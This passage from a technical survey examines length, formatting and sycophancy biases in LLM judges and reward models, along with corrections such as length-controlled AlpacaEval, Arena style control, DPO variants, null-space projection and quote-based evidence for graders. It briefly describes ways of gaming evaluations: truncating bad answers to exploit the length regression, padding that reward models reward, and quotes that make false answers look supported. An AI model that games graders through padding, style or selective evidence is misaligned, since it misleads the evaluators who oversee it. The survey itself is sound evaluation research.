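Few of these studies measure whether neutralizing formatting makes verdicts more accurate. Soumik's formatting test used pairs with the same content, so it could show a preference for Markdown but not whether that preference would lead a judge to accept a wrong answer. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a way to adjust a judge's scores for its sensitivity to formatting, and reports an 81% correlation between the adjusted and original rankings of models. The correlation measures how well the adjustment preserved the original ranking, which may itself have been wrong.

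Sun and colleagues did measure accuracy, but they changed the grader instead of the answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find ten features that responded strongly and consistently to Markdown. They then set those features to zero while a reward model scored answers. This requires access to the model's internals but no retraining.

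RM-Bench pairs right and wrong answers to the same questions, written in several styles. On the hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and on the easy ones the right answer does. Across the six reward models tested, accuracy on the hard comparisons rose by an average of 7.3 points, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Accuracy must therefore have fallen elsewhere, most likely on the easy comparisons, where formatting had been helping the models pick the right answer. The models relied less on formatting but were not much better at recognizing correct answers.

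## Adjusting scores statistically for length and style

An analyst can correct the scores after grading, usually with a regression fitted to many verdicts, instead of changing the answers or the grader. This takes no extra model calls or rater time, and it works on old verdicts.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic test of how well chatbots follow instructions. A model answers 805 instructions, and an LLM judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline model's. The judge estimates the probability that the model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The test's designers randomized the order of the answers but didn't control for length, because human raters had a similar preference for long answers. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could raise their scores considerably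 by making their models wordier.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting outcomes with two possible values, to the judge's preferences:

P(model's answer wins) = logistic(quality term + length term + instruction term)

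The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−x), turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The quality term is the model's estimated strength minus the baseline's. The length term multiplies the difference in length between the two answers by a coefficient estimated for each model. A tanh function makes the effect of this difference level off, so the thousandth extra word counts for much less than the first. The instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

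To get the length-controlled win rate, the analyst sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for every instruction, and averages the results. Suppose the quality term is 0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is zero. The raw win rate is logistic(0.8), or 69%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.2), or 55%. The model is still slightly better than the baseline, but most of its apparent lead came from its longer answers.

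Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by telling models either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows how much each model's score changed between the two instructions.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Length-controlled win rate, concise → detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 64.3% | 41.9% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 24.6% | 23.0% → 23.2% |
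| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 24.4% | 18.2% → 30.3% |

The correction almost eliminated the effect for Mixtral and greatly reduced it for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 2.1, the gap shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a brief answer can leave out something the user needed.

The correction also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking didn't adjust for length at the time, so the correlation most likely rose because the judge gave length more weight than Arena's visitors did. Closer agreement with those visitors doesn't show that the judge became better at recognizing correct answers.

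A developer who knows the formula can exploit it by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters and leaving the good ones at full length. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts that the model would do well at normal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the regression adjusted a raw win rate of 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large length coefficients, which lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which averages the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, was much easier to exploit, and the same trick gained 40.8 points.

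### Style control in Arena's rankings

AlpacaEval compares every model with one baseline, but an arena pits many models against each other, and some face stronger opponents than others. The Bradley-Terry model combines these results into one ranking. It gives each model a strength, β, and predicts each vote from the difference:

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

A computer finds the strengths that best predict the recorded votes. Arenas usually convert these strengths to a scale on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

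LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, added style to this model in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes a formula with an extra term for each of four differences between the answers: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each difference is divided by the two answers' total, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. The ranking uses only the strengths.

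Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. If two equally strong models used the same formatting, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other would win about 56% of votes. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because long answers tend to contain more lists and so the coefficient included some of the effect of length.

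Style control lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. With style control, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place on hard prompts.

Coefficients estimated in one arena may not suit another. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents train chatbots and asked visitors to compare the chatbots in two rounds of voting. They used these votes to estimate their own values for the same four coefficients.

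| Feature | LMSYS | Huang and colleagues, round 1 (95% interval) | Huang and colleagues, round 2 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

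The estimates are imprecise because they rest on about 800 votes in the first round and 1,100 in the second, but lists clearly mattered more here than in LMSYS's data. In the first round, style control cut the lead of NVIDIA's own chatbot over the best agent-trained one from 21 points (1,182 vs. 1,161) to 1 point (1,095 vs. 1,094).

In 2025, Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) extended the method to tone. Its sentiment control counts emoji and uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort each model's replies into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. When Arena controlled for both style and sentiment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. When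 they do, the tone is part of what they asked for, so controlling for it takes away credit for following the instruction.

Arena's text leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists no later change to that default through October 26, 2026. The leaderboard for models that search the web went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there.

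Scale AI, a data-labeling company, uses a similar method for Showdown, which collects votes from people during ordinary conversations with a chatbot. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Showdown adjusts for length, the amount of Markdown and loading time. Together, these adjustments moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from 1st to 4th and GPT-5 Chat from 2nd to 1st.

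Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects users saw the wait as a sign of careful thought, but slower models may also have given better answers in ways the other terms didn't capture.

### What the adjustment assumes

Some corrections of this kind are uncontroversial. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from a new kind of comparison, found that they favored the answer on the left, and added a term to remove the effect. An answer's position on the screen can't make it more correct. Length is different, because a longer answer may be longer for a good reason.

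Adjusting for length assumes that length should not affect votes between two answers of equal quality, and that the regression has measured this effect rather than the effect of something correlated with length. But the regression accounts for which model wrote each answer, not for the quality of that particular answer. If a model's longer answers are also its better ones, the length coefficient includes some of the effect of quality. Length penalties in the training of reward models have the same problem.

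Suppose a model and a baseline answer 100 medical questions, and the grader responds only to correctness and completeness. On 50 questions, their answers are equally long and equally good, and the model wins 25. On the other 50, the model's answers are longer because they include a warning that the baseline leaves out, and the model wins 40. The model's raw win rate is 65%. Its length-controlled win rate is 50%, because it wins half the time when the answers are equally long. The adjustment therefore removes the model's entire lead, although the model earned that lead by giving more complete answers.

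Suppose instead that the extra text is padding and the grader rewards it. The lengths and verdicts could be the same, but here 50% would be the right answer. A regression on lengths and verdicts alone cannot distinguish the two cases. The analyst also has to know whether the extra text improved the answers. In a 2026 study of examination answers, for example, longer answers tended to be more complete.

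Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for signs that adjustment brings a ranking closer to models' real abilities. They analyzed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. Adjusting for formatting, length and features of the language, such as variety of vocabulary, moved 36 of 116 models by ten places or more. The researchers then compared the rankings with tests that don't depend on preferences. The table shows two of the comparisons that included the most models.

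| Rank correlation with | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (38 models) | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (32 models) | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |

The differences between the raw ranking and the one adjusted for formatting are small enough to be chance, so these results don't show that the raw ranking is better. They also don't support the idea that adjustment reveals ability. On Compar:IA's public leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. This looks like an improvement to anyone who already thinks GPT-5.3 is the stronger model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below Gemini 2.5 Flash, which scores much lower on the Epoch index. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. That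 seems right, since readers can then at least see how much a model's position depends on the adjustment.

The French votes also suggest that a single coefficient for length is too crude. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among longer ones. This may be because short answers often leave something out, but a preference for length itself could also weaken as answers get longer.

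In the second round of Huang and colleagues' experiment, one chatbot's median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens, and its style-controlled score went from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 behind. Either the longer answers were better or the adjustment failed to remove the whole effect of their length.

Even a perfect adjustment for length would correct only the ranking. In the AlpacaEval example, the adjustment lowered a win rate from 69% to 55%, so length accounted for about 14 wins per 100 comparisons, but the calculation doesn't identify which 14. Subtracting the length term from each verdict wouldn't solve this. If the judge gave a longer answer a 60% chance of being better, subtracting 0.6 on the logistic scale would lower that to 45% and reverse the verdict. It would also reverse the verdict for any other longer answer with a probability between 50% and 65%, whether the answer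 was right or wrong. A developer can use the adjusted ranking to choose a model, but it doesn't help a user judge whether a particular answer is correct.

### Correcting a judge with a few true labels

Regression can only remove the effects of cues the analyst measures. Prediction-powered inference is another correction, and it doesn't require a list of cues. Experts grade a small random sample of a model's answers, an LLM judge grades those and many more, and the analyst uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error.

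Suppose the judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. In a separate random sample of 200, it accepts 82%, but experts accept only 70% of the same answers. The judge's acceptance rate is therefore too high by an estimated 12 points, and the corrected estimate of the model's accuracy is 68%. This correction works whether the errors came from length, formatting or gaps in the judge's knowledge, and the analyst doesn't have to decide which influences are legitimate. But the 12-point estimate comes from only 200 answers, and having the judge grade more answers doesn't make it any less uncertain.

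Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, worked out how many expert labels a judge can save. Their result concerns methods that give the correct score on average and use randomly sampled answers with right-or-wrong grades. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's grades and the true ones. Adding the judge's grades is then worth at most as much as multiplying the number of expert labels by

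1 / (1 − ρ²)

They also proved that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The multiplier is then at most two, so the developer needs at least half as many expert labels as without the judge, however many answers the judge grades.

The reason is that a good model makes few errors, and a judge no more accurate than the model makes enough errors of its own to obscure them. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and a judge gives 900 correct verdicts. In a favorable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. The formula gives a multiplier of 1.8, so 1,000 expert labels would be worth 1,800. If the judge's mistakes are split evenly between right and wrong answers, the multiplier is only about 1.25. A judge that accepts every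 answer also gives 900 correct verdicts but saves no labels.

A judge that usually agrees with the truth can therefore still be unhelpful for this purpose, and it can still rank models incorrectly. Dorner and colleagues used Llama-3 70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama got 79% of the questions right, but the order of the top ten models still changed substantially. With this kind of key, a model loses a point whenever it correctly answers a question that the judge got wrong, so being better than the judge can lower its score.

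The savings that Dorner and colleagues measured were mostly smaller than the theoretical limit. With yes-or-no verdicts on MMLU, the multiplier exceeded two only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B, and it was often well below that. On MT-Bench, a chatbot test with expert verdicts, the multiplier came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped, but the multiplier stayed below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the earlier studies they review, the gain was rarely more than 50%. A 50% gain would let a developer use a third fewer expert labels.

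The limit is higher when judging is easier than answering. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues showed that if a judge makes half as many errors as the model it grades, the maximum multiplier rises from two to four. Using newer, stronger judges doesn't by itself raise the limit, because developers also use them to grade newer models. The limit applies to human graders too. If crowd workers' majority verdict is less accurate than the model, their grades can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

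## Training reward models and chatbots not to favour length

A chatbot trained against a reward model that favours length will learn to write long answers, even if a leaderboard later adjusts scores for length. Developers have therefore tried to remove the preference for length during training or from the finished reward model.

"Length bias" can mean two different problems. Raters may have chosen long answers more often, so the reward model learned to favour them. Or the training objective, the formula that determines how training changes the chatbot, may favour long answers more strongly than the raters' choices justify. Correcting the formula leaves any preference for length in the raters' choices unchanged.

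*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) credits *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal, Xu and Durrett, first released in 2023) with the observation that reward models often score long answers highly regardless of how helpful they are.

One early approach changed the reward model's design. A reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, which a final component, the head, converts into a score. ODIN, a 2024 design, uses separate heads for length and quality. The length head is meant to capture the effect of length, so that the developer can use the quality score alone. This needs no extra labels, since a program can count words, but the developer must retrain the reward model. Like AlpacaEval's regression, the design can also remove credit for completeness.

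### Length in the training objective

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a chatbot on raters' choices without a separate reward model. For each question x, the training data contain a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. Training makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against a reference model, usually a copy of the chatbot from before this training. Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2024), in *RainbowPO*, compare more than ten variants of the method. In the original, an answer's implied reward is

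r(x, y) = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)

where π is the probability that the chatbot gives the answer and π_ref is the reference model's probability. Training minimizes

loss = −log σ(β[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)])

Here σ is the logistic function, and the constant β controls how closely the chatbot stays to the reference model.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same small change per token has a larger total effect in a longer answer. If training raises each token's log-probability by 0.01, the implied reward rises by 1 for a 100-token answer and by 2 for a 200-token answer. Zhao and colleagues note that chatbots trained with DPO may write answers much longer than both the chosen and the rejected answers. Simply imitating the answers raters chose would not produce such long answers.

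Length-regularized DPO, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts a penalty of α|y| from the reward that training maximizes, where |y| is the answer's length in tokens. Working this penalty through to the loss gives

loss = −log σ(β[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)] + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

The plus sign is correct, even though it gives a longer chosen answer a head start, because the formula then attributes part of the raters' choice to length and leaves less for the chatbot to learn. Suppose α is 0.01 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer. At the start of training, both implied rewards are zero, so the formula predicts the raters' choice with a probability of σ(1), or 73%, instead of the 50% it would give without the length term. The push towards the chosen answer is proportional to the remaining error, so it falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If raters chose the shorter answer instead, the push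 would rise to 0.73.

SimPO, another variant from 2024, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token:

loss = −log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ)

The constant γ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score should exceed the rejected answer's. Suppose two answers have 100 and 200 tokens, with a log-probability of −1 per token. Their sums are −100 and −200. If raters chose the longer answer and training compared the sums, training would have to raise that answer's log-probability to −0.5 per token to make the sums equal. SimPO compares the averages, which are both −1, so neither answer starts with an advantage. SimPO also saves compute because it doesn't run a reference model during training.

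Neither variant corrects biased preference labels. Suppose raters chose the 200-token answer for its padding, although it was wrong. SimPO's loss still falls when that answer's average rises from −1 to −0.9, so the chatbot becomes more likely to write the same padding and the same error. The penalty in length-regularized DPO would reduce the effect of this label on training, but it would equally reduce the effect of a label that favoured a long answer because it was complete.

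Zhao and colleagues found that averaging over tokens consistently shortened the answers of DPO-trained chatbots, whatever the value of β. Their own method, which combines averaging with other changes, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate, the usual measure in this work, from 22.9% to 51.7%. That win rate reflects an LLM judge's preferences, and neither result shows that more of the answers were correct.

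### Reward models that penalize correct long answers

In *One Bias After Another* (ICML 2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested correctness directly. They examined an older reward model based on DeBERTa and four recent ones, three from Skywork and one from AllenAI. The developers of the recent models had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers.

For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers sampled a correct and an incorrect solution from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then rewrote each correct solution to be two or three times longer, averaging 477 words. A reward model that ignores length should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct solution is the original or the longer version.

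To correct the reward models, Fein and colleagues used null-space projection. The numbers that represent an answer can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Long solutions form one cloud of points and short solutions another, and an arrow from the center of the short cloud to the center of the long one gives the direction of length. The correction flattens the space along this arrow, much as a shadow on a wall loses the depth of the object that casts it. If p is the arrow, scaled to size 1, and h is the answer's point, the corrected point is

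h′ = h − (p · h)p

Suppose a reward model represents each answer with two numbers, and the reward is the first minus the second. A short correct answer is at (2, 1), a long version of it is at (5, 5), and a short wrong answer is at (1, 0.5). Their rewards are 1, 0 and 0.5, so the wrong answer scores higher than the long correct one. The arrow from the short correct answer to the long one is (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to size 1. Projection removes each answer's component in that direction, which moves both correct answers to (0.8, −0.6), where the reward is 1.4. The wrong answer moves to (0.4, −0.3), where the reward is 0.7, so it now scores lower than both correct answers.

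The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution, before and after projection.

| Reward model | Short correct solution | Long correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

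DeBERTa performed at chance on the short solutions and got 83.7% on the long ones only because it favoured length. Projection removed that preference and left it at chance on both. The four recent models overcorrected and penalised length. AllenAI's scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct one was short, but only 56% of the time when it was long. Projection recovered most of the lost accuracy for three of these models and a small part for Skywork's Llama model.

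However, the test includes long versions of correct solutions but no long wrong ones, so it can't rule out an edit that gave every long answer a higher reward. Such an edit would also have improved the right-hand column for the recent models. Fein and colleagues also describe no check that the long versions stayed correct, so mistakes introduced in rewriting may explain some of the original drop.

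A second experiment is closer to how developers use reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 solutions to each of 807 new GSM8K questions, and each reward model selected the solution it scored highest. On average, projection raised the share of correct selections from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the average for the other four stayed at about 69.4%. Even before projection, those four models' rewards had almost no correlation with length among the 64 solutions. The recent models' tendency to score longer answers lower may therefore matter only when one answer is much longer than the others.

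Projection needs no retraining. The researchers constructed the length directions from roughly 300 to 500 questions, and applying one takes a trivial calculation per answer. But on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, the length correction lowered average accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%, and AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues call this statistically "non-inferior", but their limit for that label was a loss of five points, about the gap between first and fifth place on the test's leaderboard.

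The same technique reduced the effect of an answer's position in a list of options for some models. It also removed most of the penalty for hedging. Without the technique, accuracy was an average of 22.6 points lower when correct answers began with an expression of doubt.

Projection worked poorly on two other biases, one of which was a preference for agreeing with the user. On questions they could otherwise answer correctly, reward models accepted a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. Removing the direction of agreement from AllenAI's model lowered this rate from 50% to 36% on MMLU, the general knowledge test. But when the model was wrong and the user suggested the right answer, its acceptance rate also fell, from 83% to 37%. On multiple-choice GSM8K problems, the model became more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The model apparently represents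 agreement with a user who is right and agreement with one who is wrong in much the same way, so projection removes both.

The other was a preference for the writing styles of particular language models. Rewards correlated with an answer's resemblance to a given model's writing at about 0.1 on average, and at 0.37 for one pairing. Fein and colleagues argue that style is too entangled with content to be removed using a single direction.

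### Correcting several cues at once

Reward models learn other cues besides length. Shinoda and colleagues cite a 2025 study, *From Lists to Emojis*, as evidence that lists, links, bold type and emoji also shift reward models' preferences. Their own experiments show how such preferences can reach a chatbot. They had two small reward models, GRM and FsfairX, pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained chatbots on these choices with DPO.

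With GRM's choices, Gemma-2-9B's answers became 16% longer, but the number of bold markers per answer rose by 43%, from 14.8 to 21.2, which is more than the extra length alone would explain. With FsfairX's choices, length rose by 22% and bold markers by 26%, so most of the extra bold type may have come with the extra text.

Shinoda and colleagues' correction targets five cues: length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks and bold type. Using 500 examples, they found the neurons, or individual units of the reward model, whose activity rose or fell most consistently with each cue. They then fixed those neurons at their median values whenever the model scored an answer. This affected 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model, GRM, and less than 0.1% in another, FsfairX. The correction required no retraining, but choosing how many neurons to fix took 100 trial runs.

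They compared this with two corrections for length alone. A length penalty subtracts one point per 1,000 characters. A regression method estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the estimate. The table shows FsfairX's accuracy on RM-Bench. In the benchmark's hard comparisons, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
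| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixed neurons | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The regression method reversed the bias in FsfairX, which became much better at rejecting elaborate wrong answers but much worse at accepting elaborate right ones, with no overall gain. Fixing neurons avoided this damage, but mainly because it changed so little. It helped GRM slightly more than FsfairX, raising overall accuracy from 68.0% to 68.6%, though the simple length penalty reached 68.9%. Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their method avoids improving one kind of comparison at the expense of the other, but a developer who wants the most correct verdicts on this test would still choose the length penalty.

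The length penalty had a different drawback in training, because it tilted the labels towards shorter answers. Among the pairs that GRM labeled, the longer answer won 55% of the time without a correction and only 26% with the penalty. Gemma's answers then became shorter than they had been before this training, and contained more exclamation marks. In all four combinations of chatbot and reward model, the penalty gave the highest length-controlled win rate but lowered the raw win rate. Which correction looks best therefore depends on whether the win rate is adjusted for length.

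Shinoda and colleagues also tested the chatbots on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Fixing neurons raised scores in three of four settings, by 0.3 to 1.0 points, and lowered the score in the fourth by 0.3. TruthfulQA measures correctness more directly than a win rate does, but changes this small could easily be chance.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, report much larger gains. Their method covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and agreement with the user. It changes only the reward model's head, whose weights w turn an answer's numbers into a score. For each attribute, the researchers estimate a direction C and calculate new weights:

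w′ = w − λ[(w · C)/(C · C)]C

When λ is 1, this is geometrically the same as null-space projection, but applied to the weights instead of the answers. Liu and colleagues choose λ separately for each attribute. For each new set of answers, the method selects up to four attributes that strongly affect the rewards, without needing to know which answers are better. The table gives average accuracy for five reward models. The retrained versions received further training on preference pairs designed to reduce bias.

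| Test | Original | Retrained | BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard comparisons | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% |
| Mathematics only | 40.9% | 46.1% | 48.0% |
| Code only | 32.4% | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% |

The mathematics and code results are the most relevant to correctness, but even after the edit they are below the 50% expected from guessing. They also come only from hard comparisons, in which the right answer is always the plainer one. Arena-StyleConflict is similarly one-sided, because Liu and colleagues built it from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

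Like Yin and colleagues' formatting test, these tests can't detect overcorrection, which the method could well cause. Liu and colleagues pick the λ that changes rewards the most while lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by no more than two points. When λ is above 1, the edit overcorrects and penalizes the attribute. Without results for the easy comparisons, it is unclear how much of the 8.3-point gain on RM-Bench comes from better discrimination between good and bad answers and how much comes from a new preference for plain ones.

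BiasReducer doesn't change the reward model's other parameters and adds almost no computation when scoring an answer. It takes more preparation than the other two edits because it uses about 54,000 labeled preference pairs and a set of rewritten answers to learn the attributes. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B against an edited reward model, its answers averaged 285 words, compared with 331 under the original. Claude Sonnet 5 rated their quality slightly higher, at 4.53 out of 10 compared with 4.29. For Llama-3.2-3B, the average fell from 318 to 291 words and the rating hardly changed. Nobody checked whether more of the chatbots' answers were correct.

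## Giving human graders quotes and evidence to check

Quotes and other evidence give graders new information about whether an answer is true, which editing a reward model or adjusting its scores does not. Graders only get this information if they take the time to read the evidence.

### Links, citations and quotes

Evidence usually comes in one of four forms. A link gives the address of a page. A citation attaches a source to a particular claim. A verbatim quote puts the source's words next to the claim. A verified quote is a verbatim quote that software has found in the source.

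| Form | What a rater can see without opening the source | What the rater still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Link | Which site the page is on | Whether anything on the page supports the answer |
| Citation | Which source goes with which claim | Whether the source supports that claim |
| Verbatim quote | Whether the quoted words support the claim | Whether those words are in the source |
| Verified quote | Whether words known to be in the source support the claim | Whether the context changes their meaning, and whether the source is right |

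The forms also take different amounts of time to check. A passage from the QuALITY reading test has roughly 3,750 words, which take about 16 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Wen and colleagues' raters had three minutes. At the same speed, a 50-word quote takes about 12 seconds to read.

An unverified quote is quick to read but risky, because language models invent quotations, as Wen and colleagues' reading model did. Even a verified quote can mislead when read without its context. For example, "The drug halved deaths" may be an exact quote from a page whose next sentence reports that the journal retracted the study.

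### GopherCite

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) introduces GopherCite, an early system of this kind built from DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher. GopherCite sends the user's question to Google Search, drafts up to 64 answers from the resulting pages, and adds a supporting quote to each. A reward model then picks the draft it scores highest. Like a human rater, the reward model is given the quote but not the rest of the page.

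The researchers used constrained decoding to keep the quotes exact. A language model writes one token at a time by assigning a probability to every possible next token. While GopherCite writes a quote, software rules out every token that would not continue a passage in the retrieved pages. If the only passage containing "The setting takes place in" continues with "Florida", the model can't write "Georgia". Without this constraint, the largest model's quotes were exact about 75% of the time. The constraint does not apply to the answer itself.

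In some of the examples used to train the model on this format, the quote joined separate passages with an ellipsis. This can change the meaning even when every fragment is exact.

Raters judged separately whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. An answer was plausible if it was a reasonable, on-topic reply. It was supported if the quote was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. Raters had to mark an answer as unsupported if they knew it was false or needed any information beyond the quote, and they were not allowed to search the web.

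On 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers both plausible and supported. On 121 questions that asked for an explanation, the figure was 67%. When the system declined to answer the 30% of questions on which its reward model gave the lowest scores, the figures rose to about 90% and 80%.

For the factual questions, the researchers also showed raters answers known to be correct, with evidence of varying quality. The answers stayed the same, so differences in the ratings came from the evidence.

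| Evidence shown with the correct answer | Rated plausible and supported |
|---|---|
| Random sentence from the right Wikipedia article | 3.5% |
| First sentence of the article | 19.1% |
| Sentence with the most similar wording | 51.3% |
| Passage chosen by a human annotator | 83.5% |

These raters clearly read the quotes, because the random sentences would have done much better if the mere presence of a quote had impressed them. But the researchers had selected raters who agreed with their own judgments, and the task asked about support directly, so less careful raters might do worse. "Supported" is also a poor substitute for "correct". A developer who rejected every unsupported answer would have thrown out almost half of the correct answers in the third row because their quotes were badly chosen.

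The opposite error, in which a quote convincingly supports an untruthful answer, is more serious. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported. Raters who saw the same answers without the quotes, but with lists of correct and incorrect answers, judged only 22.4% truthful. At least 36.9% of the answers were therefore convincingly supported but not truthful. One answer was that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, supported by a quote from a page about the company's slogan. Another was that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, supported by a quote describing the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

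TruthfulQA is deliberately difficult, so the share would probably be much lower on ordinary questions. Some of the errors also come from requiring a quote. Few pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the system has trouble giving the true answer. Menick and colleagues point out that "No US President was ever an AI researcher" is similarly hard to support with a short quote. A quote can also be accurate but selective, for example if it comes from the one study that found an effect when several others did not.

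### Evidence or an AI's verdict

GopherCite's raters judged the quotes that came with an answer. A separate AI system can instead look for evidence about an answer that another model wrote. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested how much of such a system's work raters should see.

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. The AI assistant split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected verified quotes, explained its reasoning, and gave a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

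The assistant's verdicts were right for 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was 62% or lower, the majority verdict of several raters was right for 71.3%, compared with 60.5% for the assistant. A developer could therefore accept the assistant's confident verdicts and send the other sentences to people.

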